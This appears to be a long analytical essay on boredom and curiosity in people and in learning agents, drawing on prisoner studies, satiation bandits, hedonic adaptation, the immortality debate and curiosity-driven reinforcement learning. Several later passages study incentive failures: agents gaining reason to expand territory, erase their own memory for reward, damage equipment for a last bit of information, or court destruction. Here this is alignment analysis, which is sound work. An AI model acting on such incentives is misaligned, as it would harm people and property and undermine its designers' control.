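People who become withdrawn may still need novelty. In a wartime experiment in Minnesota, 36 men on a starvation diet became lethargic but thought about food constantly. A bored polar crew might likewise long for something new but lack the energy to look for it. Or their preferred level of stimulation may have fallen, so that a quiet evening is now enough. Trudel's account of a flexible set point allows for this.

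Bringing something new to the station in midwinter, such as an unseen film or a visitor, would help distinguish these explanations. People with an unmet need for novelty should respond eagerly, while people whose set point has fallen should care less than they did in the autumn. The McGill students looked forward to tests and then found them tiring. This fits an unmet need in people who have become less able to satisfy it, although the students had been in the cubicle for days, not months.

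### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement lose company, control and variety all at once, and most are not there by choice. Some harm themselves, which is the kind of act we would expect if the worried argument were right. In *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates*, Fatos Kaba and colleagues (2014) analysed the medical records of 244,699 stays in New York City jails. Only 7.3% of the stays included any time in solitary, but those stays accounted for 53.3% of the acts of self-harm. After adjusting for length of stay, serious mental illness, age and ethnicity, they found that the odds of self-harm were about seven times higher for people who had been in solitary.

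Solitary confinement is strongly associated with serious self-injury, and some of the acts were fatal. This is much weaker evidence that people hurt themselves to get new experiences. Jails don't choose people for solitary at random, and those sent there for breaking rules may already be more impulsive or distressed. Prisoners also have a practical reason to harm themselves, because an injury can get them moved out of solitary or help them avoid it, and those who do it for that reason are not looking for a stronger sensation.

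*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe et al., 2010) found less deterioration among isolated prisoners in Colorado than its researchers had expected. The study followed about 250 male prisoners for a year. Some spent about 23 hours a day in single cells, while others lived in the general prison population or in a prison for people with psychiatric problems. The men in single cells began with more symptoms than the general population, but on average they did not get worse. Many improved slightly early on, as did men in the comparison groups.

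Critics have objected that many of the segregated men had already spent time in punishment cells before their first test, so the study could have missed early harm. Some men in the comparison groups also spent time in segregation, which would make the groups more alike. Most of the measures relied on what prisoners were willing to say about themselves.

The two studies also measured different things. The New York study counted self-harm, which occurred in 1,303 jail stays, or about 1 in 190. Acts that rare could become several times more common without much effect on the average questionnaire score of the 250 men in Colorado. The Colorado averages suggest that most prisoners can endure a year of monotony without steadily deteriorating, but they are weak evidence about how often a few will do something drastic.

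## Does tiring of familiar things lead to escalation or to rotation?

Someone who has tired of a song may love it again next month, or may never want to hear it again. If interest recovers after time away, a bored agent can rotate among things it already knows. If it doesn't, the agent has to look for something new. An agent may also get used to a level of stimulation rather than to a particular thing, and then need more and more of it.

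Three invented cases show how much this matters. The sums are illustrations, not findings from any study.

### Interest that recovers

Suppose that an activity the agent last did k steps ago pays

reward = 1 − 0.5ᵏ

An agent that repeats one activity at every step gets 0.5 each time. If it alternates between two, each has two steps to recover and yields 0.75. If it rotates through five, it gets 0.97 per step out of a possible 1.

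Now offer the agent a single risky novelty worth 1. With five activities, the novelty pays only 0.03 more than the activity it replaces. The detour also gives the five activities an extra step of rest, which adds about 0.08 over the next round. The agent would therefore accept a cost of up to 0.11, and no more. An agent with fewer activities would accept a much higher cost:

| Activities in rotation | Reward per step | Highest acceptable cost of a novelty worth 1 |
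|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Nederkoorn's students, who had a loop of table tennis and a shock button, were in something like the first row.

A novelty that the agent can repeat is worth more, because it joins the rotation. A sixth activity adds 0.016 to the reward at every later step, which a patient agent with γ = 0.99 would value at about 1.6. An eleventh would be worth only 0.05 to the same agent.

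But recovery restores only the original appeal of familiar things. If a new option is worth 50, like the room behind the playroom agent's locked door, even an agent with ten fully recovered activities gains 49 more by choosing it than by repeating one of them. Rotation protects against drastic novelty only if new things are not much more rewarding than the familiar ones originally were.

Computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. In a recharging bandit, an option's reward depends on how long ago it was last picked. *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (2022) assumes that each option's reward stops rising after a finite recovery time.

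The best policy is some form of rotation, but the exact schedule can be hard to find. A greedy agent always takes the option with the highest immediate reward. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Immorlica that this agent still gets at least half of the best possible total if each extra step of rest adds less to an option's reward than the one before. According to *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023), the same two researchers also found a planning method that gets arbitrarily close to the best total, given enough computation.

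Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, keep track of how satiated the agent is with each option:

reward = b − λs

where b is the reward from a fresh option, s is the satiation with it, and λ is how strongly satiation hurts. Each time the agent uses the option, s goes up by 1. A fixed fraction of s then carries over to the next step, so s shrinks while the option rests. In one of their illustrations, b is 3, λ is 1.5 and the fraction is 0.8. Without the random variation they include, repeating that option indefinitely would drag its reward from 3 down to −3. Alternating between two such options would settle at 0.33 per step, and rotating among five at 2.27.

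Liu and colleagues prove that if all the options are alike, the best policy is to cycle through them in a fixed order. A greedy agent does this without planning, because the option it chose least recently always gives the highest reward.

If the options differ, the greedy agent can overuse its favourite. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1. The favourite gives 1.875 when fresh, and half of its satiation carries over at each step, with λ = 1. Over four steps, the greedy agent takes the favourite every time and collects a total of 5.375. An agent that takes the duller option at the third step, so that the favourite can recover, collects 5.75. Planning ahead makes this agent more willing to accept a dull option for a while.

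Rest can also be part of the rotation, so an agent that tires of things doesn't necessarily need to find a replacement. Suppose an agent has only the option that sinks to −3, but may do nothing for a reward of 0. Its best regular schedule is to use the option once every four steps and do nothing the rest of the time.

### Interest that never returns

In the second invented case, each activity gives a reward of 1 the first time and half as much each time after that, and waiting doesn't restore it. After ten rounds of five activities, doing any of them again gives only about 0.001. Rotation only spreads the decline over more activities. The agent would now give up almost 1 unit of reward for a novelty worth 1, compared with 0.11 when its five activities recovered.

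The agent now prefers any new activity whose rewards outweigh its drawbacks to the activities it already knows. As in the information theories of boredom, extremity has no value of its own, so the agent chooses a drastic act only if it offers a greater net reward than the milder options or those options have run out. If the drawbacks of every remaining new activity outweigh its rewards, an agent that is allowed to do nothing will stop.

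*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies options whose average reward falls as the agent uses them more. One motivating application is online advertising, where people tire of seeing the same advertisement. If the agent knows each option's current average reward, its best policy is the greedy one of always choosing the highest, because saving an option for later won't improve its reward.

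*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) distinguishes options that wear out only with use, like a puzzle book, from those that lose value as time passes, like today's newspaper. Greedy choice is best if all the options are of one kind, but it can fail if the agent has both. Someone who prefers puzzles may do better to read the newspaper first, since the puzzles won't lose value in the meantime. How much the newspaper is worth depends on how quickly the puzzles will wear out, which a learner can't know in advance. An agent with both kinds of option may hurry toward a novelty because it is about to disappear.

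*Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (2022) models an agent with an unlimited supply of new options. Their starting rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each option can lose value only when the agent uses it. There are always more options with starting rewards near 1, so the agent can keep its reward high by replacing those that wear out.

However, most of the options it tries will be disappointing, and it takes ten tries on average to find one worth more than 0.9. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 untried options does lasting harm and the agent can't tell which. By the time it has found 100 good replacements, it will have tried about 1,000 options, and the chance that at least one was harmful is about 63%. The agent runs this risk even though it has no preference for extremes, because it keeps tiring of its favourites and has to try unfamiliar options to replace them.

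### A baseline that rises

In the third invented case, the agent gets used to a level of stimulation:

reward = stimulus − baseline

The baseline starts at 0 and closes a tenth of its gap to the stimulus at each step. A constant stimulus of 1 therefore gives a reward of 1 at first, then 0.9, then 0.81, and only 0.35 after ten steps. To keep its reward at 1, the agent has to escalate, raising the stimulus by 0.1 at every step, from 1 at the start to 11 after 100 steps.

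Rotation doesn't help here if all activities share the same baseline. The baseline changes by a tenth of each reward, so the rewards over any period add up to ten times the change in the baseline. If the baseline ends where it began, the negative rewards from dull activities cancel the positive ones from exciting activities, and the total is zero. After 100 steps the baseline is 10, so returning to the original stimulus of 1 would give a reward of −9.

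If each activity has its own baseline, that baseline can fall while the agent does something else, much as in a rebounding bandit. Whether the agent escalates or rotates therefore depends largely on whether getting used to one activity also dulls the others.

Economists use a similar equation in models of habit formation, in which people enjoy consumption only to the extent that it exceeds what they are used to. A far-sighted person then has a reason to save luxuries for later. With the numbers above, an extra treat worth 1 adds 1 to the total reward if it comes on the last of ten days, but only 0.39 if it comes on the first, because it makes the next nine days seem duller. Foresight therefore slows the escalation, and a limited budget eventually stops it, but a constant standard of living still stops being exciting after a while.

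### How people tire of pleasures

People's enjoyment usually declines with repetition. ISSEP's *Bored?*, an article by a researcher who studies this decline, describes laboratory experiments in which people replay a fun game or rewatch a fun video and gradually enjoy it less. It cites Jeff Galak and Joseph Redden's 2018 review of such experiments.

People tire of familiar things at different speeds. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays constant, declines steadily or drops quickly. Those whose enjoyment stays constant have little need to rotate or escalate.

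For everyone else, it matters more whether enjoyment comes back. In a 2011 experiment by Leonard Epstein and colleagues, people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. But when Galak, Redden and Justin Kruger (2009) played people the chorus of their favourite song 20 times in a row, their enjoyment had barely recovered three weeks later. Waiting a week between servings keeps much satiation from building up, but the satiation produced by so many repetitions in a row can last for weeks. The people who heard the song may also have remembered how sick of it they were.

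This fits the advice in *Hedonomics*, a chapter on what affects happiness, to spread out the episodes of a television series instead of watching them all in two days. Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky (2012) review evidence that variety helps people sustain happiness. In their account, each person has a "set range" of happiness, and varied activities help them stay near the top of it. The benefit of variety is therefore limited, as in the recovery case, where a tenth activity adds almost nothing.

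Some kinds of adaptation look more like a rising baseline. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) define hedonic adaptation as a weakening of people's emotional response to good or bad circumstances. Their review, *Hedonic adaptation*, covers research on food, noise, imprisonment and growing wealth. A person can take a break from a favourite food but not easily from being richer, so the original pleasure of being richer has little chance to return.

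Drug tolerance is the clearest example of escalation. In the opponent-process theory, which Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974, a strong feeling triggers an opposite reaction that starts later, lasts longer, and grows with repetition. A regular drug user therefore gets less pleasure from the same dose and feels worse when it wears off, and a larger dose temporarily restores the pleasure. Rotating among similar drugs gives limited relief, because tolerance to one opioid partly carries over to others.

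Tolerance fades during a long break, which can make it dangerous to return to the old stimulus. In the invented case, a stimulus of 11 gives a reward of 1 to an agent whose baseline is 10, but a reward of 11 if the baseline has returned to 0. Similarly, people who return to their old dose of an opioid after weeks without it can die of an overdose.

Solomon and Corbit also applied their theory to frightening experiences. Novice parachutists are terrified before they jump and relieved afterwards. With practice, the terror weakens and the relief grows into elation, so a dangerous activity can become more attractive as it becomes familiar, which is the reverse of local satiation. Someone attached to a dangerous activity in this way may keep doing it without wanting anything new.

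Most everyday pleasures probably recover at least partly if people space them out, though drug use can escalate when tolerance carries over between uses. But these findings are about enjoyment, and a curiosity drive seeks information. A meal is satisfying again because the body has used up the last one. Nothing similar happens to a fact unless the person forgets it. An agent with perfect memory in an unchanging world would therefore never regain curiosity about what it had already learned. In a changing world, its knowledge goes out of date, which is why the agents that Agrawal and colleagues simulated kept returning to neglected tasks.

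### Switching too fast

Even if people can relieve boredom by changing activities, they may do it badly. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) tested this with online videos and articles in seven experiments with 1,223 people. In the first, 140 people spent ten minutes with a set of boring videos and ten minutes with a set of interesting ones. They skipped to the next video a median of eight times in the boring set and four times in the interesting one.

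In an experiment, 159 students were more bored when they could switch between seven five-minute videos than when they had a single ten-minute video, with average ratings of 3.72 and 3.26 out of 7. They also paid less attention and found the videos less meaningful when they could switch. Another 231 students had only imagined watching videos with and without the option to skip. Of these, 81% preferred to have the option, and on average the group predicted that it would make them less bored.

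The result was similar when 166 students could skip around within one long video. When 174 students chose their own videos on YouTube, being free to switch raised boredom only from 2.49 to 2.74, and the difference disappeared when the analysis included their boredom at other points in the session.

The participants in the last two experiments were adults recruited online, with an average age of about 40 in one and 36 in the other. One experiment used articles and the other used videos, and neither showed an overall difference in boredom between the two arrangements. People were about 0.4 to 0.5 points more bored with whichever arrangement came second.

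Tam and Inzlicht suggest that exposure to many videos may raise people's standards, so that a single video then seems dull. In the last experiment, people rated their boredom with the single video at 2.69 if they had switched first and 2.04 if they hadn't. Higher standards would produce this difference, but the passage of time could explain most of it, because people who started with the single video also became more bored when they moved on to switching. However, boredom didn't rise in a similar way in pilot tests where people watched several videos, which is evidence against that explanation.

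The evidence that switching can backfire is reasonably good for students, though the effects are small. It is not strong evidence against rotation, because the researchers gave people new videos rather than old favourites whose appeal had had time to recover. In most of the experiments, they also chose videos that were about equally interesting, so switching couldn't lead to anything much better. Tam and Inzlicht expect that changing to a different activity, such as exercise, probably relieves boredom.

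Their preferred explanation is that switching prevents people from becoming absorbed. The invented example of recovery leaves this out, because each activity gives its full reward as soon as the agent starts. If the first step of every activity gave no reward, an agent that switched at every step would get nothing, however many activities it had. People may need to stay with an activity long enough to enjoy it, then leave it until they want it again.

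### An endless life

Rotation might work for years and still fail eventually. Philosophers have debated whether it would fail in an immortal life. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

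Williams thought her boredom was no accident. If her character stays the same, everything that could happen to someone like her and matter to her has already happened. If her character changes enough for new things to matter, it's unclear whether the later person can fulfil the hopes that made her want to go on living. Her boredom makes her lose interest in everything and stop, rather than rotate or escalate, although in her case stopping is irreversible.

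John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures are "self-exhausting" but others are "repeatable". A person who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may not want to climb it again, but she can enjoy good meals and music many times. Fischer argues that a sufficiently varied mix of repeatable pleasures need not become boring in an endless life any more than in an ordinary one. According to the philosophy website Against Professional Philosophy (2020), his view is that people have to spread these pleasures over time rather than repeat them obsessively, so he is in effect recommending rotation.

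In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) object that Williams's supporters sometimes treat a person's projects like the books in a large but finite library, which an immortal would eventually finish. This comparison leaves out the possibility that new projects will appear, and it assumes that nobody wants to reread a book.

Fischer's reply depends on how completely interest recovers. If it recovers completely after each rest, the same pleasure can last for ever. But suppose a pleasure regains only 99% of its previous value each time. Someone who enjoys it once a week would hardly notice the weekly decline, but after 100 weeks it would be worth 37% of its original value, and after 500 weeks less than 1%. Rotating among more pleasures would delay this decline but not prevent it.

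Existing experiments can't settle which is true over centuries, since Epstein's participants ate macaroni for only five weeks. Many people still enjoy their favourite foods after decades, which offers some support for Fischer. Cave and Fischer continue the debate in *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, where Cave counts boredom among the problems an immortal would face.

Fischer's examples also show that an immortal who cared only about learning would find most pleasures self-exhausting, because each discovery is new only once. To keep enjoying life, she would have to forget things, live in a changing world, or keep finding new things to learn. Someone who also enjoyed music and dinner could take a break from discovery without being bored.

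## Can interest in each thing run out while the drive as a whole has no limit?

In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described curiosity as a "Lust of the mind" that exceeds "the short vehemence of any carnall Pleasure". He thought bodily pleasures are intense but brief, whereas people can go on enjoying new knowledge. Paganini (2018), in *Hobbes Philosopher of Curiosity*, considers him the most important theorist of curiosity in early modern philosophy.

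Hobbes also noticed that particular things lose their effect, writing that "no man Laughs at old jests". But in a later chapter he denied that happiness is "the repose of a mind satisfied", and he thought people could no more live without desires than without senses.

Interest in each thing can run out while the drive as a whole never ends. Whether the total delight is bounded depends partly on how quickly interest fades. If a delight is worth 1 in the first hour, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, its hourly value fades toward zero, but its total passes 10 after 12,367 hours and eventually exceeds any number. If its value instead halves every hour (1, 1/2, 1/4, …), the total never exceeds 2.

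The total also depends on how many things there are. If each thing can give at most 2 points, 100 things can give at most 200, but an endless supply of equally interesting things can give an unlimited total. So an agent can tire of everything it meets and still have an unbounded total, either because its interest fades slowly enough or because it never runs out of new things.

### The value of more territory

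Engineers have tried exploration bonuses that fade at different rates. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) describe two in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*. One gives 1/√n on the nth visit to a place. The other gives 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards. They call it the "salesman reward", after the puzzle of the travelling salesman who has to visit every city. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) also mentions a bonus of 1/n.

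Suppose an agent spreads 10,000 visits evenly over either 100 or 10,000 places. The totals below ignore travel time and discounting, and include a constant bonus for comparison.

| Bonus on the nth visit | 100 places, 100 visits each | 10,000 places, one visit each | Larger territory pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | the same |
| 1/√n | 1,859 | 10,000 | 5.4 times as much |
| 1/n | 519 | 10,000 | 19 times as much |
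| 1, then 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times as much |

In the second row, for example, the agent earns 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + … + 0.10 = 18.59 from 100 visits to one place, and it has 100 such places.

An agent that never tires of anything has no reason to leave the smaller territory. The faster an agent loses interest in each place, the more the extra territory is worth to it. So a designer who makes an agent tire of things sooner, hoping it will settle for less, may give it more reason to expand.

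But fast fading also makes each new place worth less over the agent's lifetime. If the territory grows only from 100 places to 200, the agent with the 1/√n bonus gains about 690 points, the one with the 1/n bonus about 380, and the one that cares only about first visits 100. These gains are 37%, 73% and 100% of what each agent could earn in the original 100 places, so the relative gain still rises with the speed of fading. But if the agent loses 5 points to reach each new place, it loses 500 points for all 100, and only the agent with the 1/√n bonus gains enough to expand. Fast fading favours expansion most strongly when there is a lot of new territory and the agent loses few points reaching it.

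To plan ahead, these agents also need to keep track of their visits. A learning agent normally receives the bonus without observing the visit counts used to calculate it, so nothing it observes explains why its rewards change. Creus Castanyer and colleagues added the counts to what the agent observes, and their agents explored better. An agent that observes its counts can learn that a place will soon stop giving a bonus, and head for new territory before it does.

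Whether interest in a place runs out depends on what counts as the same place. A robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so if every image counts as a separate place, the robot can earn the full bonus at almost every step without leaving the room. Designers avoid this with pseudo-counts, which use a predictive model's response to an observation to estimate how familiar it is. If the model treats two rooms as alike, visiting one also lowers the bonus for visiting the other.

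Designers also have a reason not to let the bonus fade too fast. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour if its bonus after n visits never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1/n. Roughly, the error in an average of n noisy measurements shrinks like 1/√n, so a bonus of 1/n can become negligible before the agent has learned what it needs to know.

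The total from the slower-shrinking bonus of 1/√n has no limit, even in a tiny world. With four places, an agent that visits them equally often earns 394 points in 10,000 visits and 3,994 in a million. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that a similar bonus adds up to infinity in a world with four possible observations, whatever the agent does.

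But the average reward per step tends to zero, so the drive weakens even though the total reward is unbounded. In the world with four places, the average falls from 0.039 over the first 10,000 visits to 0.004 over the first million, so a steady reward of 0.01 from something else would eventually be more attractive than another visit.

### Rewards with a limit

Some curiosity rewards are limited by how designers define them. With a learning-progress reward, for example, the agent earns reward each time it reduces its error. Similarly, the agent that Yu and colleagues designed earns reward for closing the gap between its two forecasts.

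If an agent's error falls from 8 to 5, then to 3, then to 2, it earns 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is its initial error minus its final error. The intermediate errors cancel out, so the total is the same however many steps the learning takes. Errors can't fall below zero, so if the world stays the same, the agent can never earn more than its initial error of 8.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a reward of this type, inspired by evidence that people monitor their learning progress as they explore. The title refers to curious agents that get stuck watching static. This reward avoids that problem because agents make no learning progress by watching static.

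The agent has to measure its error on the same material each time. Otherwise it could watch static, with an error of 8, then turn to a blank wall, with an error of 0, and earn 8 points for the drop in error without learning anything. It could repeat this without limit.

Knowledge-seeking agents have a different kind of limit. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed a theoretical agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, with no teacher to reward it. Orseau and colleagues later adapted the idea to worlds that involve chance. Their agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each (its prior). It updates these probabilities after every observation, and its reward is the information gained, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities.

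Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about which world it is in:

entropy = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possible worlds

where p is the probability of each world. The information that the agent expects from its next observation equals its present entropy minus the entropy it expects to have afterwards. If H₀ is the entropy at the start and H₁, H₂ and so on are the expected entropies after each step, the total expected reward after T steps is

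(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ) = H₀ − Hₜ, with t = T.

Entropy is never negative, so the total cannot exceed H₀, the uncertainty in the prior.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use the same cancellation to analyse an agent called Inq. Inq seeks ordinary rewards but sometimes explores instead, more often when it expects to learn more. Its prior covers the infinitely many worlds that a computer program could simulate, but the more complicated worlds get such small probabilities that the prior's entropy is still finite.

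Viteri and colleagues have a simpler example, also with infinitely many possible worlds. A machine has an alarm that may ring once or never. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to its never ringing, 1/4 to its ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2 bits.

When the machine starts, the agent can inspect it to find out whether the alarm will ever ring. Inspecting it gives 1 bit immediately, and listening to find out when the alarm rings gives another bit on average. If the agent skips the inspection, it can still expect 2 bits in the long run just by listening.

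The limit of 2 bits is an average, and an agent can get more if something unlikely happens. If it skips the inspection and the alarm rings at the ninth opportunity, that observation is worth about 9 bits. The agent gave this a probability of 1 in 1,024 at the start.

An agent can reach the limit without learning everything it could have. If it inspects a machine whose alarm will never ring, it learns this immediately. If it skips the inspection, it can't inspect later, and however long it listens, it can't rule out that the alarm will ring. The total is 2 bits either way, so without discounting the agent has no reason to prefer inspection. With discounting, it prefers to inspect because earlier information counts for more.

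How a designer measures a change of belief matters too. In another of their examples, an agent can either learn four unknown bits all at once or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. A reward for information gives 4 points for all four bits and 3 for the three. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, learning all four at once gives 1.875, while learning three separately gives 1 each time, or 3 in total, so the agent gets more reward from the option that leaves one bit unknown.

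### What removes the limit

The curiosity of an agent that treats noise as novelty has no limit. In the alarm example, the agent can choose to play with a display instead of inspecting the machine. A fair coin toss determines the colour on the display, and the agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the colours. But if it is rewarded for surprise, measured as log₂(1/p) for an observation with probability p, it still receives 1 bit of reward from every toss. Viteri and colleagues prove that such an agent always skips the inspection, however patient it is, as long as it discounts the future at all. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) draws the same distinction in general terms, between information-seeking agents and entropy-seeking ones, which noise distracts from finding out what world they are in.

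An agent that finds noise endlessly rewarding explores poorly, but it may be fairly safe. Its total reward has no limit, yet it can collect that reward by watching a screen of static forever. It has no reason to go anywhere unless something threatens its access to the static.

Forgetting can also remove the limit on learning progress. Suppose the agent whose error fell from 8 to 2 forgets everything, and its error returns to 8. If it loses 6 points for this, relearning the material only brings its score back to where it was. But if the designer counts improvements and not losses, the agent earns 6 points every time it relearns the material, or 600 points for 100 repetitions. An agent that could erase its own memory would then have a reason to do it. This would keep it busy with familiar things, much as rotation does when interest recovers.

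Suppose the world keeps producing things to learn, for example because someone gives the agent a new puzzle every morning with an answer worth ten bits. Rewards for progress on each day's puzzle then add up to 3,650 bits a year, with no limit on the total. For a knowledge-seeking agent, whether the total has a limit depends on its list of possible worlds. If the list treats the answer to every future puzzle as a separate unknown fact about the world, the agent's initial entropy is infinite, and so is the information available to it.

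The list may instead include a world in which someone chooses a puzzle at random every morning. Once the agent is confident that it lives in that world, it learns nothing more from today's answer about which world it is in. It treats the answer like the result of a coin toss and loses interest, even though it could still solve the puzzle.

The same applies to Cohen, Catt and Hutter's example of a chatbot whose conversation with a person never returns to the same state. A chatbot that got a bonus for every new state could always earn more. Inq's curiosity would still fade, because its finite prior entropy limits how much it can learn about the rules that produce those states. So an endless supply of new experiences doesn't give every curiosity drive an unbounded total.

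Finally, an agent may be able to create its own novelty. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Jürgen Schmidhuber offered a single principle to explain curiosity, beauty, art, science, music and jokes. The principle is that learners seek ways to describe their experience more briefly. As Viteri and colleagues define it, the reward is

bits needed by the old description method − bits needed by the improved method,

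with both methods applied to the same record of past experience. If an agent finds a pattern that shortens its record from 1,000,000 bits to 400,000, it earns 600,000 points. It can earn them only once, so each pattern satiates completely.

The record keeps growing, however, and the agent can add to it. It might compose a piece of music whose structure it does not yet fully understand, then earn points by working out the structure. An agent with limited computing power can learn from its own work in this way, just as a person can know all the rules of chess and still have much to learn about how to win. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would gain nothing, because it would already know everything that followed from the rules it had used.

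A drive of this kind could have no limit and still lead an agent to explore very little of the world. A composer or a mathematician can find new things for years at the same desk. An agent would choose between this kind of work and exploring the world according to which gives it more reward for its effort, and the definition of compression progress gives no reason to expect that to be desk work.

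### The last part of the reward

Even a firm limit on the total does not restrict what an agent will do to reach it. Suppose the agent in the room whose wiring holds ten bits can learn the last bit only by burning out the circuit. If it loses nothing by doing the damage, one more point is enough reason to do it, as with the locked door, even though the agent already has nine.

An agent may also always have a little more information to gain. If it is 99% sure which of two worlds it is in, it has about 0.08 bits left to gain. At 99.9999%, it has about 0.00002 bits left. That is still above zero, so an agent with no other reward will keep testing. Making all its rewards a thousand times smaller would not change its choices, because the same option would still have the largest reward.

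An agent can also keep exploring forever while the chance that it explores at any given step falls to zero. If the chance is 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third, and so on, the agent explores about 7.5 times on average in the first 1,000 steps and 14.4 times in the first million, and this average grows without limit. The result about BoMAI's exploration probabilities also does not rule this out, because the squares of these chances add up to only about 1.64.

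Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible, from wherever they have ended up, in any world that a program could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that trying something once more will bring the highest reward forever, so it has to keep trying everything. The paper shows that the agent is therefore certain to eventually either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

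The general proof assumes that no course of action in the real world brings nearly the highest reward forever. The result holds without that assumption for Inq and two similar agents, even though Inq has only a finite amount of information to gain.

The theorem allows unlimited time and gives no estimate of how soon the disaster will come. It also applies to agents that must perform well in every possible world, an extreme requirement. A purely knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to be more careful, since it may have little left to learn once it is in an inescapable trap. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to such traps. This protects the agent's own future learning but doesn't necessarily protect anyone else.

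Agents that value information only for the rewards it will bring later can stop exploring altogether. Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that has two buttons and a discount factor of 0.9. One button always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it may give 0 forever. At the start, the agent values trying the uncertain button once at an average of 0.59 per step and ignoring it at 0.50, so it tries the button.

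If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent keeps to the button that gives 1/2. It still doesn't know whether the other button will ever work, but finding out would mean giving up more reward than the answer is worth to it.

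## Do curiosity-driven learning agents avoid irreversible actions or seek them?

When a curiosity-driven agent dies in a video game, it usually returns to the start, where it has seen everything before. It gets little curiosity reward there, so it could learn to avoid dying. But the agent may have seen little of the moments just before a death, which would make danger attractive. In 2018 researchers reported both patterns, in two papers with several authors in common. The experiments are old by AI standards, but the exploration bonuses they tested are still used, including to train language models.

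### How the bonuses fade

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for errors in predicting what would happen next. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network converts each image on the screen into a list of numbers, called features.
2. A second network takes the current image and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next image.
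3. The agent receives the squared distance between the predicted and actual features as its reward.
4. The second network learns from the result, so it makes a smaller error the next time something similar happens.

If the network predicts features of 0.2 and 0.5, and they turn out to be 0.8 and 0.1, the reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the network later predicts 0.7 and 0.2 in the same situation, the reward falls to 0.02.

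This bonus does not fade if the next image is random. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, the agent took much longer to learn its way to the goal.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* avoids most of this problem by setting a prediction task with a fixed answer. One network has fixed random weights, so it always converts a given image into the same arbitrary list of numbers. A second network learns to predict the first network's output, and the agent's reward is the squared error of the prediction. The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as the agent sees more like them. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers trained the second network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the network's error on new images of that digit.

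*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) considers it a serious drawback when the curiosity reward disappears, because the agent loses its motive to explore. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues the opposite, that a good curiosity reward should fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings work.

Both bonuses produce local satiation, so a new room is enough to revive the agent's curiosity.

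### Dying in video games

Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with curiosity as their only reward. They also removed the signal that a game had ended. An agent that receives this signal treats all later rewards as zero, which gives it a reason to stay alive whatever it is curious about. Without the signal, the agent treated death as "just another transition".

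The agents still avoided dying, which Burda and colleagues attribute to familiarity. In Breakout, for example, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and so harder to predict. Running out of lives restores the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software stopped working properly.

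These agents scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers computed the features. In a few games they did worse. The agents avoided dying because death restarted the game and returned them to familiar scenes, which earned little curiosity bonus. If losing a life had opened a level they had never seen, the same bonus would have rewarded dying.

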